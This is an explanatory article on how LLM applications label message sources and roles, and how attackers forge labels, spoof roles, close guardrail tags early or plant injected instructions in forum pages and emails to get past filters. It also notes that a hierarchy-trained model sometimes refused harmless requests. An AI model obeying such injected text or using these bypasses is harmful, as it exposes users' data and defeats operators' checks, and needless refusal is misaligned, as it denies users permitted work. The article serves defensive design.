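# Source labels for messages in LLM applications: why trusted code, not user input, must set them

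## How an LLM application records where text came from

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation of it. Companies usually build an application around such a model. The application is ordinary software that gathers text from several places, combines it into one input, sends that input to the model and acts on the reply. Customer-service chats, email assistants and coding agents all work this way. Some of the text comes from the developer who built the application, some from the person using it, and the rest from third parties, such as the author of a web page or another company's computer system.

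An LLM application attaches a source label to each piece of text, recording whether it came from the system, the user interface, a web page, or an API (application programming interface, a channel through which one program sends data to another). The label determines how strictly the application checks the text and how much authority the text has over the model's behaviour, so anyone who can change the label can change both.

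### One request through a help-desk assistant

Suppose a shop that sells printers runs a help-desk assistant on its website. A customer writes that her printer shows an error code and asks whether the warranty covers a repair. The assistant needs her question and three other pieces of text. The first is a set of standing instructions written by the shop's developer, including a rule that staff must approve every refund. The second is an order record with the purchase date and a free-text note, which a delivery company's system has sent through the API. The third is a public forum page that explains the error code, which the assistant will have to fetch.

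The developer's instructions are stored in the application's own files. All other text comes from outside and first passes through an entry handler, the code that receives one kind of data. The chat window, the API and fetched pages each have their own handler. Each handler sits at a trust boundary, the point where data passes from a party the application does not control into code it does control. The route is clear when the text arrives, but the application cannot reliably work it out later from the words alone, since a forum post can read exactly like a customer's question. The handler therefore records the route immediately as the source label.

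The text and its label then go to a filter, code that checks for dangerous content and uses the label to choose which checks to run. Next, in prompt assembly, the application arranges the pieces into a list of messages. Each message has content and a role, which is the source label that the model's API uses. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, defines five roles: "system" for messages that OpenAI adds, "developer" for messages from the application's developer, "user" for input from end users, "assistant" for the model's own output, and "tool" for the output of a program. The application sets the role, and the model never generates it. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists a reorganised edition of the *Model Spec* dated October 29, 2026.

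For the help-desk request, the list might look like this:

| Text | Source label in the application | Role in the message list |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's standing instructions | system | developer ("system" in many other APIs) |
| Order record from the delivery company | API | user |
| Customer's typed question | user interface | user |
| Forum page on the error code | web page | tool |

Prompt assembly can lose information about where text came from, as with the order record. The API has no role for a business partner's data, and OpenAI describes the user role as also "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". The shop's code can distinguish the customer's text from the delivery company's, but once both are in user messages, they have the same role. A careful developer would mark the record as untrusted text inside its message or pass it in as a tool result.

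Providers also arrange the same information differently, as *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows in a comparison of the main APIs. One of OpenAI's two interfaces represents a tool's output as a message with the tool role, and the other represents it as a separate type of item. Anthropic's API places tool output inside a user message, in a block with its own type, so code that checked only the message's role would mistake a fetched web page for the customer's own words.

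### From a list of messages to a stream of tokens

A chat template, a fixed format specific to the model, turns the list of messages into one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words that each have a number. The model receives this sequence. For the help desk, it starts with a marker that opens a message, then the name of the developer role, the standing instructions, and a marker that closes the message. The order record and the customer's question follow as separate messages in the same format, each labeled "user". At the end, the template adds an opening marker and the word "assistant", and the model continues from there.

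If these markers were ordinary text, anyone could type them. The customer could close her own message early and open a new one in the developer's name, and the resulting stream would be identical to one in which the developer had written it. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) compare this to SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form becomes part of a database command, and note that OpenAI already treated it as a potential security issue in 2023.

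Special tokens are reserved tokens that mark message boundaries, and ordinary text should never produce them. *Inside the Prompt* (Yeung, 2026), an article for the security company HiddenLayer, gives an example using the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which converts text into numbers. When the tokenizer treats the markers as special, the header of a system message becomes three tokens (200264, 17360 and 200266). When the same characters arrive as ordinary text, they become thirteen tokens, mostly punctuation and fragments of words. The word "system" is token 17360 in both versions, so only the markers around it distinguish a real header from a typed one. In Yeung's procedure, the software converts the content of each message first and adds the special tokens afterwards, and the protection against forged headers depends on that order.

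In principle, special tokens make it easy to determine the source of any passage by looking back to the most recent one that opens a message and reading the role name after it. Edelman and colleagues point out that a two-layer neural network could do this lookup. However, ordinary training doesn't force a model to learn it, and models also pick up cues from the style and layout of the text.

On the model's first run, the help-desk stream ends before the forum page because the application has not fetched it yet. The model generates a tool call, which is text in a set format that names a program and its inputs. Application code then runs the program. The page comes in through its entry handler, gets its label, passes the filter and joins the list as a tool message, and the model runs again on the longer stream. This loop repeats until the model ends its turn. Tool calls also allow text to have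 effects outside the conversation. Fetching a page is fairly harmless, but a tool call could also issue a refund or email another customer's order history to a stranger.

### How code and the model use the label

Ordinary code applies exact rules to the label. If the shop's filter removes links from anything labelled "web page", it does so every time, however persuasive the page is. But the code only reads the stored label and can't check whether it is true, so a false label makes the code apply the wrong rule.

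The model has no comparable rule, only a tendency learned from many training examples of how to treat text under each role. Developers came to rely on this tendency because of prompt injection, in which text from a less trusted source gets a model to treat it as an instruction. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes direct injection, in which the application's end user supplies the text, from indirect injection, in which the text sits in third-party material such as a search result. A customer who types that the refund rule no longer applies is attempting direct injection. A forum post that asks any AI assistant to send out the customer's order history is an attempt at indirect injection. Either attempt can succeed even when every label is correct.

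Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI traced these attacks to a lack of privileges. Models of the time gave text from strangers about the same priority as text from the developer, which they compared to an operating system that runs every program with full access to the machine. Their remedy was to train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which instructions from more privileged roles take priority when instructions conflict. System messages ranked highest, followed by user messages, the model's own outputs, and tool outputs. The model should still follow a lower-ranking instruction that fits the purpose of the higher ones, so a car-sales assistant should switch to Spanish when a customer asks. The model should ignore an instruction that does not fit, or refuse if it cannot simply ignore it.

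To teach this, they generated two kinds of training examples. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a twenty-line poem in Spanish, into parts, placed the parts at different levels of the hierarchy, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For incompatible instructions, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking instruction. They treated every instruction found in web pages or tool output as incompatible. After training GPT-3.5 Turbo this way, they reported a 63% improvement in defence against attempts to extract the system message. They also reported over 30% more robustness to jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety training), although the training data included none. The trained model sometimes ignored or refused harmless requests.

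The hierarchy has since gained more levels. OpenAI's 2025 specification ranks its own fixed rules first, then system, developer and user messages, then default guidelines. Tool output, quoted text and anything marked as untrusted have no authority unless a higher instruction grants it. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a training method for five levels and compares the hierarchy to older security models in which data from a lower level may not alter a higher one.

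Models learn to give some roles priority over others, and adding more levels to the hierarchy does not enforce that preference. OpenAI wrote in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its production models did not yet fully follow the specification, partly because training cannot cover every situation and because a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in new settings. Yeung concludes that roles and hierarchies steer a model but do not form a hard security boundary, and that sensitive operations need controls outside the model. Some of those controls are also models. Yeung and colleagues describe coding agents in which a second model reviews each proposed action and uses the roles in the conversation to judge whether the user authorised it, so a wrong role can mislead both models.

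Even a correct label records only the route by which text arrived, which doesn't establish who wrote it. In an example from OpenAI's specification, a user pastes in an article and asks for a summary, without noticing that the last line tells the assistant to search the user's email and forward what it finds. The text did come from the user, but someone else wrote the dangerous part. OpenAI says the model should notice the odd instruction and ask before acting, which is sensible but relies on the model's judgement.

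### What the attacker controls

The relevant attacker for source labels controls the content of some inputs. At the help desk, this could be the customer, who can type anything and alter the data her browser sends, including hidden fields. It could also be someone who can write in an order's note field, or anyone with an account on the forum. The attacker may know in detail how the application works, but cannot change its code, use its secret keys, or alter the model's weights, the numbers set by training.

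Published experiments differ in what the attacker can see and control, so their results are not directly comparable. In the experiments by He and colleagues, the attacker can write files that a coding agent will read, but not the user's request, the developer's instructions or the permission settings. In *ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025), the attacker controls only the text that a tool returns and sees neither the user's request nor the application's internal prompts. Edelman and colleagues give the attacker more freedom, since their attacker can place any characters in a tool's output and the application does nothing to neutralise them.

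Source labels can help only under the restriction on code and keys, because someone who can rewrite the entry handler can write any label.

### Three ways to forge a label

The delivery company's order record is structured data with named fields. Suppose one field is named "source" and the entry handler copies its value into the application's own label. Whoever writes the record can then enter "system" and forge the label before the model reads the record. The same fault can occur with roles. OpenAI lets developers send any sequence of developer, user and assistant messages, including assistant messages that the model never produced. That is reasonable for developers, but if the shop's server accepts a finished message list from the browser and forwards it unchanged, every customer can do the same.

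**Having the application mislabel the text.** Here the entry handler does its job and the error comes later. The application labels the forum page correctly, then stores part of it as a task for another model to work on, and presents that task as a user message. This is trust promotion, a fault in which text from a less trusted source ends up under a more trusted label. He and colleagues, who call it instruction privilege escalation, define it with three levels, tool < user < system-effective, where the last covers any text that can constrain an ordinary user request. Write P(c) for the level at which content c first enters the application, and Pₖ(c) for its level after the application has rebuilt the model's input k times. Escalation has occurred when

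Pₖ(c) > P(c).

The condition concerns only the label. It holds even if the model refuses the request, and even if every component is running as its makers configured it. The level depends on how the application loads the text, not on the words or the file that holds them. According to He and colleagues, the coding agent Codex loads a project file named AGENTS.md at the user level, while Kimi and OpenCode load a file of that name at the system-effective level. The same text enters at the tool level if it is in an ordinary file that an agent opens with a file-reading tool.

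An attacker can also imitate a source label inside the text itself. The forum page may contain characters that look like chat template markers, or a passage written like a customer's request. This is called role spoofing, and it aims to make the model take the text for a message from a more privileged role. ChatInject is an attack of this type. The application's record stays correct and the filter still treats the page as a web page; only the model mistakes the source of the text. Defenders face a different problem with a forged field or a mislabelled copy, which corrupts the record itself, so that both the exact rules in the code and the model's learned habits rely on false information.

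## What a forged source label does to a filter

A filter against prompt injection has to detect text that tells the model what to do, but a developer's standing instructions also do that. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers such a filter in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, a set of checks for applications that run models on its Bedrock service. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* gives the example of a bank whose developer writes that the model is a polite banking assistant. An attacker types that it is a chemistry expert and asks how to make sulfuric acid. Both the developer and the attacker give the model a role, which only the developer has the right to do, and a filter can't tell from the wording who wrote which instruction.

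A filter that scanned both sentences equally strictly would therefore tend to flag the developer's as well. The security company Protect AI publishes an open detector that sorts text into "benign" and "injection". Its *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* advises against running the detector on system prompts because it flags harmless ones as injections. Lakera sells a similar filter, and its *Guard API Endpoint* tells developers to send their instructions in separate messages with the system role, so that the filter doesn't flag them as attacks. The developer's instructions go along with every request, so a filter that blocked them would block every customer's requests.

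Which requests are legitimate also depends on which outside source the text comes from. Microsoft treats direct and indirect injection as separate threats because the attacker is a different person in each. A customer who types "cancel my order" is using the help desk as the shop intended. The same words in a forum page about printer errors are suspicious because a forum page has no orders to cancel. A developer therefore has good reason to be strict with web pages, less strict with customers and lenient with the application's own instructions.

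### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the help desk's filter gives every text a score from 0 to 1, where a higher score means that the text looks more like an attack. The source label sets the threshold at which the filter blocks. Write f(x) for the score of text x and t(s) for the threshold that belongs to label s. The filter blocks x when

f(x) ≥ t(s).

Suppose 100 hostile messages arrive. Six score below 0.3, 14 from 0.3 up to 0.5, 68 from 0.5 up to 0.95, and 12 at 0.95 or higher. The table shows the result under each label for one message that scores 0.72 and for all 100.

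| Source label | Threshold | Message scoring 0.72 | Hostile messages blocked | Hostile messages let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| web page | 0.3 | blocked | 94 | 6 |
| user interface | 0.5 | blocked | 80 | 20 |
| API | 0.5 | blocked | 80 | 20 |
| system | 0.95 | passes | 12 | 88 |

Suppose all 100 messages sit in the note field of the delivency company's order records. With the correct label, "API", the filter blocks 80 of them. If the attacker forges the label "system" through the record's "source" field, the filter blocks only 12. The messages are the same in both cases, and the filter works as its developer configured it.

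A smaller promotion also helps the attacker. If text from forum pages gets the label "user interface", 20 hostile messages get through instead of 6.

An attacker who can choose among several labels needs only one that works. Let S be the set of labels within the attacker's reach. Text x gets through if f(x) is below t(s) for at least one label in S, which is the same as saying that f(x) is below the highest threshold in S. The effective threshold is therefore

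t*(S) = max t(s), taken over all labels s in S.

While S includes "system", the effective threshold is 0.95, and tightening the web-page threshold from 0.3 to 0.1 makes no difference to this attacker. Removing "system" from S lowers the effective threshold to 0.5, even if the attacker can still switch among the other three labels. Anyone who can delete the label can also choose whatever default the code uses when it finds no label.

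Some applications don't scan messages from certain sources. This has the same effect as setting the threshold above 1, the highest possible score, so a forged label for such a source would let all 100 messages through.

The formula assumes that a text gets the same score under every label. In many products, the label also selects the detector. Lakera, for example, lets a developer choose which detectors run on which parts of a conversation, such as the content of user messages. The same text can then get a different score under each label, so there is no single effective threshold. The attacker looks for any label under which the text scores below that label's threshold, so the weakest check still decides the outcome.

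AWS released a close counterpart to this example in June 2026, an interface named InvokeGuardrailChecks. According to AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application*, it returns a score between 0 and 1 for each check and blocks nothing itself. The developer's code sets the threshold and decides whether to block the text, try again or ask a person to review it. The calling application also supplies a role, which can be system, user or assistant. AWS's *Concepts* states that "The role labels the origin of the content". AWS suggests running checks after a tool returns a result, but there is no tool role, so the developer has to decide which of the three a fetched web page should have. AWS doesn't say whether the role affects the score. If the developer's code sets a different threshold for each role, that code has the same weakness as the help desk's filter.

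### Input tags in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails

InvokeModel, an older Bedrock interface, lets an application send the developer's instructions, search results and the customer's question as one block of text. So that Guardrails can tell these parts apart, the developer puts an opening and a closing tag around each part it should check, as AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* describes. One prompt can contain several tagged parts, but they can't be nested.

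Guardrails uses a label with just two values, tagged and untagged, and sends untagged text to the model unchecked. AWS intends this for system prompts, search results from trusted documentation, and earlier turns of the conversation, which the application may have checked already. Leaving them untagged avoids false positives and makes the check faster and cheaper. But if the help desk left the delivery company's order record untagged because the company is a business partner, anyone who can write in the note field could send text to the model without any filtering.

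If a prompt has no tags, the filters for harmful content, such as hate or violence, check all of it, but the filter for prompt attacks checks none of it. A developer who forgets the tags therefore loses the check that depends on knowing the source, while the other filters keep blocking text and the guardrail appears to work. A quick trial in AWS's web console wouldn't expose the mistake either. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* notes that checking only part of a prompt is possible from program code but not from the console.

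Bedrock's other interfaces have different rules. In Converse, which takes a list of messages, the developer marks text by placing it in a separate guardContent block of the message. AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026) covers a third interface that checks whatever text the application submits, without running a model.

| Interface | How the developer selects text | What Guardrails checks if the developer marks nothing |
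|---|---|---|
| InvokeModel | tags inside the prompt | the whole prompt for harmful content, and nothing for prompt attacks |
| Converse | guardContent blocks | all text in the messages, and nothing in the system prompt |
| ApplyGuardrail | submits the text separately | not applicable, since the application submits only what it wants checked |
| InvokeGuardrailChecks | submits messages with roles and a list of checks | not applicable, for the same reason |

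According to AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*, once the messages contain a guardContent block, Guardrails skips all message text outside such blocks. A developer who wraps only the customer's newest question, perhaps to give it extra attention, therefore exempts the rest of the conversation from checking. Guardrails handles the system prompt separately and checks it only if it also contains a guardContent block.

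Converse also doesn't filter tool results, tool descriptions or the inputs the model writes for a tool call, so the forum page in the help-desk example would reach the model unfiltered even with a correct label. AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* shows developers how to close that gap by adding three checkpoints around an agent's tools.

### Why the tag needs a random suffix

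The tags for InvokeModel appear in the same text as the customer's words, so a customer could type one. AWS therefore builds each tag from a fixed prefix and a suffix that the application chooses. The application passes the suffix to Guardrails in a separate setting, and Guardrails recognizes only tags that have it.

Suppose the help desk used the same suffix for every request and a customer learned it. She could begin with a harmless question, type the closing tag, and continue with her attack. Guardrails would treat the closing tag as the end of the text to check and the attack as untagged text, which it doesn't process but the model still reads.

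AWS recommends a new random string for every request to prevent this. The customer writes her message before the application picks the suffix, and a suffix she learned from an earlier request no longer works. The suffix also needs to be long enough that an attacker can't try every possibility. AWS accepts suffixes of 1 to 20 letters and digits. If capital and small letters count as different characters, there are only 62 possible one-character suffixes, and an attacker could put a closing tag for each of them into a single message. With 20 characters there are about 7 × 10³⁵ possibilities. The sample code in AWS's guide uses "xyz" as its suffix, so a developer who copied it unchanged would use a suffix anyone can look up.

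The random suffix stops outsiders from closing a tag early, but it can't correct an application that puts the tags around the wrong text. The suffix is less necessary in Converse, because its blocks are fields in JSON, a standard text format for structured data. If the application builds the request with an ordinary JSON library, text that a customer types can't end a field.

### Separate inputs in Microsoft's Prompt Shields

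Prompt Shields, Microsoft's filter for prompt attacks, takes the user's prompt in one field and a list of documents in another, so the field serves as the source label. In Microsoft's sample request, the user prompt is an instruction to play a character without restrictions, and the document is an email with an instruction for any digital assistant reading it to forward private information. The filter returns true or false for the prompt and for each document, but no score, so a developer can't set a threshold for each source.

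That choice changes what the filter is designed to detect. Microsoft's *Prompt Shields* lists four classes of attack for user prompts: attempts to change the system's rules, invented conversation turns, role-play and encoded text. For documents, it lists the same four and six more, including fraud, malware and commands to gather or delete information. The longer list makes sense because a customer may ask for information or a deletion, but a document shouldn't. If the help desk sent the forum page in the user's field, the page would go through a check designed for the four classes, and an instruction to send out the order history belongs to one of the other six. The check might still catch it, but Microsoft gives no detection rates for text in the wrong field. It also warns that Prompt Shields can miss attacks and flag legitimate prompts.

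Microsoft's current platform for building AI applications, Foundry, checks user input for user attacks, and checks both user input and tool responses for document attacks. If the developer turns on the document check for tool responses, it covers fetched pages, which Guardrails skips in Converse. Microsoft suggests that developers who get too many false positives consider exempting trusted sources from the document check. The advice is reasonable, but it creates another exemption, and an attacker would then want their content labeled "trusted".

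An older Microsoft guide, for the classic Foundry portal, has developers mark documents inside the prompt instead. The marker is a "documents" tag between triple quotation marks, and it is the same in every application. The guide also has developers escape the document's text by JSON's rules, which replace line breaks and quotation marks with codes, so that Microsoft's safety system can parse it correctly. Those rules don't require changing angle brackets, so a closing tag typed into a document could survive the escaping. The guide doesn't describe Microsoft's parser, so it's unclear whether that tag would end the document early. If it did, the text after it would count as part of the surrounding message. In a user message, that text could still go through the check for user prompts. In a system message, where one of Microsoft's examples places a document, the default checks wouldn't cover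 it because they apply only to the latest user message.

A message's position in the conversation can also work as a label. Lakera screens only the latest exchange and uses earlier messages as context, because it assumes previous calls have screened them. AWS gives the same reason for leaving conversation history untagged. That assumption fails if a server accepts a finished message list from the browser, because an attacker could then put hostile text in an invented earlier turn that no filter has checked.

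### What the documentation leaves open

Product documentation is good evidence of how an interface works and which decisions the vendor leaves to the application. According to the AWS, Microsoft and Lakera documentation, the application states the source by placing a tag, setting a role or choosing a field. None of the three vendors describes a way for the filter to verify it.

Documentation is weaker evidence of what the software does in practice. AWS's guide to Converse says that Guardrails skips all text outside guardContent blocks, but later says that a filter for forbidden words would still catch a word outside them. It also lists system prompts among the text that Guardrails evaluates, but its table of cases shows Guardrails ignoring a system prompt without a guardContent block. A developer can settle such questions by testing, since Guardrails can report how many characters it checked.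 One sample response reports 39 of 72 characters checked, which is the exact length of the sentence that AWS's example puts in a block. None of these guides reports how often attackers get past the filters with a forged label, or how many applications still use a fixed suffix.

### Would one threshold for every source be safer?

Forging a label helps an attacker get past the filter because different labels have different thresholds. One remedy is to use the same threshold t for all text. The maximum threshold over any set of labels is then t, so an attacker gains nothing at the filter by switching labels, and accidental mislabelling no longer weakens the filter.

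Suppose the developer's own instructions, which tell the model to disregard any claim that a refund needs no approval, score 0.8. A single threshold of 0.5 blocks every request, because every request includes those instructions. Letting them through requires a threshold above 0.8, which also admits the hostile message that scored 0.72. At 0.95, 88 of the 100 hostile messages pass even when correctly labeled, so attackers no longer need to forge a label to get them through.

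A better version of the proposal leaves the developer's instructions out of the scan, since the application reads them from its own files, and applies one threshold to everything that arrives from outside. At 0.5, the filter blocks 80 of the 100 hostile messages, whatever their outside label. At 0.3, it blocks 94 but also refuses more honest customers' questions. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 honest questions score between 0.3 and 0.5, and one message in 1,000 is an attack. The stricter threshold then refuses nearly 290 more honest questions for each additional attack it stops. For web pages, the same strictness may do little harm, because the assistant can often fetch another page. Lakera describes its own threshold levels as this kind of trade-off, where a customer who tolerates more risk can accept only very confident detections and get few false positives.

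AWS has moved further from uniform treatment, arguing that different steps in an agent's work need different levels of protection. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) describes separate checks for jailbreaks, prompt injection and attempts to extract the system prompt, which developers can run independently. AWS profits from selling configurable filters, but Microsoft's two lists of attack classes also support its argument. A command to delete data can be normal from a customer but alarming in a document, and a single threshold on a single score cannot express that difference.

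A small application whose outside sources carry similar risks can still sensibly use one threshold for all outside text. The filter then needs the label only to tell whether text came from the application's own files, which the application can determine without reading the data. A mistake there would be worse than in the original example, however, because text mistaken for the developer's would skip the scan, and all 100 hostile messages would get through. Using one threshold also doesn't change how much authority the model gives to a role. A hostile message that scores 0.4 passes a threshold of 0.5 under any label, but if it has the system role, the model will tend to follow it as the developer's instruction.

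## Why the label must be set by trusted code

In the filter example, the attacker got past the checks by writing "system" in a field that the entry handler copied into the application's own label. The argument against letting this happen has four steps:

1. The source label changes how much privilege a text has. It selects the filter's checks and, once it becomes a role, affects how much authority the model gives the text.
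2. An attacker controls some of the application's inputs, such as a chat message, the note field of an order or a forum post.
3. If the application computes the label from those inputs, the attacker can supply whatever input produces the label they want, and so chooses their own privilege.
4. The label may therefore depend only on facts the attacker can't set, such as which entry handler received the data or which credential that handler verified.

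Write the label as g(a, h), where a is the data an attacker can alter and h is the set of facts they can't. The attacker can then reach every label in

S = {g(a, h), for all possible a}.

The same S determined the filter's effective threshold. If g ignores a, S contains a single label, and nothing the attacker writes will change that label.

An attacker can still choose how their text enters the application. For example, a customer could post on the forum instead of typing into the chat window, and the application would label her text "web page". This does no harm, because she gets the treatment the developer intended for anyone who posts there. A credential, such as a secret key, is also data that the sender supplies. But a sender without the key can't make the check succeed, so the result is outside their control as long as the key stays secret.

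### Integrity levels

Computer security has an older theory for this problem. In the 1970s the US Air Force wanted a shared computer that could hold classified data, and the rules for it mainly covered who could read what. *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE report by Kenneth Biba, addresses who can change what. It gives every program and piece of data an integrity level, which ranks how far it can be relied on, given who could have influenced it. For example, many ordinary programs may read a database of interstate transport routes, but hardly anyone should be able to alter it, because military logistics would depend on it in an emergency.

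A system can block a direct change by comparing the program with the data it would write. Indirect sabotage is harder to stop because a trusted program does the damage after using data that a malicious program prepared. According to MITRE, preventing this requires knowledge "of both the ultimate source and transfer path of the accessed information". A source label can record the source.

MITRE's low-water mark policy keeps track automatically. Write I(s) for the level of program s and I(o) for the level of data o. When s reads o, the program's level becomes

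min(I(s), I(o)),

and s may modify o only if I(o) ≤ I(s). Each program in a chain can therefore write only at or below the level of what it has just read. It follows that if information travels from one piece of data to another through any number of programs, the last piece can't have a higher level than the first.

The label is itself data in the application. A label that can grant the developer's authority needs the developer's integrity level, because changing it has much the same effect as changing the developer's instructions. Under the low-water mark policy, a handler that reads the order record drops to the record's integrity level and can no longer write such a label. The application would have to set the label before any code reads the record, or set it with code that never reads the record.

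MITRE also found that this policy has "rather disagreeable behavior". A program that reads one low-level item can no longer modify anything above that level until it restarts. A help-desk assistant that fetched a single forum page would stay at the page's level until the conversation ended, and couldn't issue even a refund that staff had approved. Applications therefore need a controlled way to raise trust.

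### Several authors and indirect influence

One message may have several authors, and then no single source seems right. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, supplies a rule for this case. Every piece of data has a class, and an operator ⊕ gives the class of anything computed from two pieces. Write A → B when information in class A may flow into class B. A value computed from inputs with classes A₁ to Aₙ may go into a place with class B only if

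A₁ ⊕ … ⊕ Aₙ → B.

The combined class is the least restrictive class that is at least as restrictive as every input's class. Denning's examples mostly concern secrecy, where combining secret and public data gives secret data. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) also applies the rule to integrity, where combining trusted and untrusted text gives untrusted text. So if the help desk's model wrote a summary from the customer's question and a forum page, the summary would get the forum page's level.

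Some sources have no natural ranking. For instance, it isn't obvious whether the shop should trust its delivery company more than a customer. A lattice can leave such sources unranked. In one of Denning's examples, the class of a record is a set of properties, such as medical or financial, and combining two classes gives the union of the sets. An application can similarly label a mixed message with a set of sources. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) proposes this for AI agents that run continuously on their owner's computer. In its design, each item, including text the model wrote, carries the tags of everything that contributed to it, so an attacker can't remove a tag by getting the model to paraphrase.

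Under this rule, almost everything in a long conversation ends up with the least trusted label, a problem Siddiqui and colleagues call label creep. They try to reduce it by propagating only the labels of inputs that influenced the output. But they assume the input labels are "given and correct", and combining labels can't correct one that was wrong when the text arrived.

Denning's paper also shows that "computed from" in the third step covers more than copying. Consider the statement

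if a = 0 then b := 0,

where b starts with some other value. Afterwards, anyone who looks at b can tell whether a was 0, even if the program never executed the assignment. Denning calls this an implicit flow. Suppose the help desk's code starts every incoming record with the label "system" and changes it to "API" when it finds a partner number. The code never copies a label from the record, but a sender who leaves out the partner number keeps "system". A model that reads a text and guesses who wrote it has the same weakness, since its guess also depends on what the attacker wrote.

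### The entry handler as a confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, lost its billing records. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. That directory also contained the billing file. When a user named the billing file as the place for debugging output, the operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write to it and let the compiler overwrite it.

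The compiler had authority from both the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and it had no way to indicate which authority it was using. An entry handler that copies the "source" field has the same problem, because an outsider chooses the label and the handler writes it using the authority the application gave it.

Hardy rejected having the compiler check the name because users had legitimate reasons to name files in other directories, the billing file wasn't the only sensitive one, and the directory's name didn't exist when the programmers wrote the compiler. A handler that rejects the word "system" would have a similar problem. If the developer later adds a "staff" label with special rights, the old check will let it through.

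Tymshare instead added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities. A capability both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it, so a user can pass on only access they already have. For labels, this would mean giving the chat window's handler a capability to write only the "user interface" label.

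An authenticated caller can also become a confused deputy by relaying a stranger's text. Maloyan and Namiot describe an attacker who emails an agent's owner a tip about a daily health check that includes a web address, and the agent stores a summary of the email. Days later, the owner asks the agent to set up the health check from that email, and the agent creates a scheduled job that sends data to the attacker's address. Checking the owner's identity wouldn't stop the attack, because the owner did make the request. Maloyan and Namiot traced this attack through the source code of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, but left measuring how often it succeeds for later work.

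A verified credential therefore justifies a label only for what the caller contributed. The email's text should keep its own label in storage, and the scheduled job should carry both the text and that label. Separate labels don't work when the delivery company sends its own words and a stranger's in one field, because the handler can't separate them. That field's label should be no higher than the one the shop would give the least trusted person whose words the company forwards.

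### When an attacker may influence a rise in trust

A help desk has to act on what customers tell it, so it must sometimes raise its trust in that information. In security theory, endorsement means treating information as more trustworthy than the sources that influenced it. The conditions for safe endorsement came from research on the release of secrets.

Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness* (2006), develop a property that Zdancewic and Myers had introduced earlier. A program has robust declassification if attackers can affect neither what secret information it releases nor whether it releases any. They illustrate this with a program of one line:

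if x then y := declassify(z).

The program copies the secret z into the public variable y when x is true. An attacker who can change x controls whether the release happens, and one who can replace z controls what is released. An attacker who can do neither learns no more by interfering with the program than by watching it.

An attacker must not control the decision to endorse a text, which means raising its trust, but may control the text itself, because the purpose of endorsement is to accept something an outsider wrote. *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) therefore sets two conditions. The program must make the decision to endorse in a trusted context, which excludes implicit flows from the attacker's data. The program may endorse only information that its writers could have read, a condition the paper calls transparent endorsement.

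One example is a sealed-bid auction in which Bob can't read Alice's bid but can construct a bid equal to hers plus one without opening it. If the auctioneer accepts Bob's bid as trustworthy, Bob always wins by the smallest possible margin. Another example is a password checker, which has to trust a stranger's guess enough to report whether it is right. If the program allows the guess to contain secrets, faulty code can submit the real password as the guess and log in someone who doesn't know it. Earlier systems for checking information flow accepted both programs.

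The same fault could occur at the help desk. Suppose staff approve refunds with a secret code, and the model can read it. Someone writes on a forum page that the assistant should add "the staff code" to a refund request, and the model does so. If the application finds the correct code and labels the request "staff", the label is wrong, because the person who wrote the text never knew the code. A credential shows who sent a request only if the sender supplied the credential, so the application has to verify it at the entry handler, before the model can add anything.

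Cecchetti and colleagues prove their results for a small programming language in which every value has an exact label. The proofs could extend to the code that sets an LLM application's labels, but they can't be used to predict how the model will react to a text. They also don't cover persuasion, so a staff member's approval counts as trusted input even if she gave it because of a hostile message.

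### Why a sender may lower its own label

The delivery company may know that a customer's neighbour wrote the note on an order. The shop would benefit from this information, and it can use it without trusting the company more. Let c(h) be the highest label that the facts about the handler and the credential justify, and let r be the label that the sender claims. If the labels have a ranking, the application can set

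label = min(c(h), r).

The result is never above c(h), whatever r is. A false claim of "system" therefore changes nothing, while an honest claim of "web page" leads to stricter treatment. Where labels have no ranking, Denning's operator has the same effect, because combining the claim with c(h) can only add restrictions. Similarly, a filter may lower a label because a text looks suspicious, but it must never raise one because a text looks harmless.

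Letting senders lower a label works only if the lower label is at least as restrictive in every respect. In products where the label also selects the detector, text labelled "web page" might skip a check that applies to customers. An attacker would then gain by claiming the lower label. The permission must also cover only the sender's own text. If a customer could lower the label on the developer's instructions, the model might stop following the rule about refunds.

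### Precedents in email and web browsers

Email has dealt with forged labels for years. When a message arrives, the receiving mail server can check whether it comes from the domain in its sender address. The server writes the result into a header called Authentication-Results, which spam filters and mail programs read later. The header is ordinary text at the top of the message, so a spammer can include a fake one with the name of the recipient's own server and a pass for every check.

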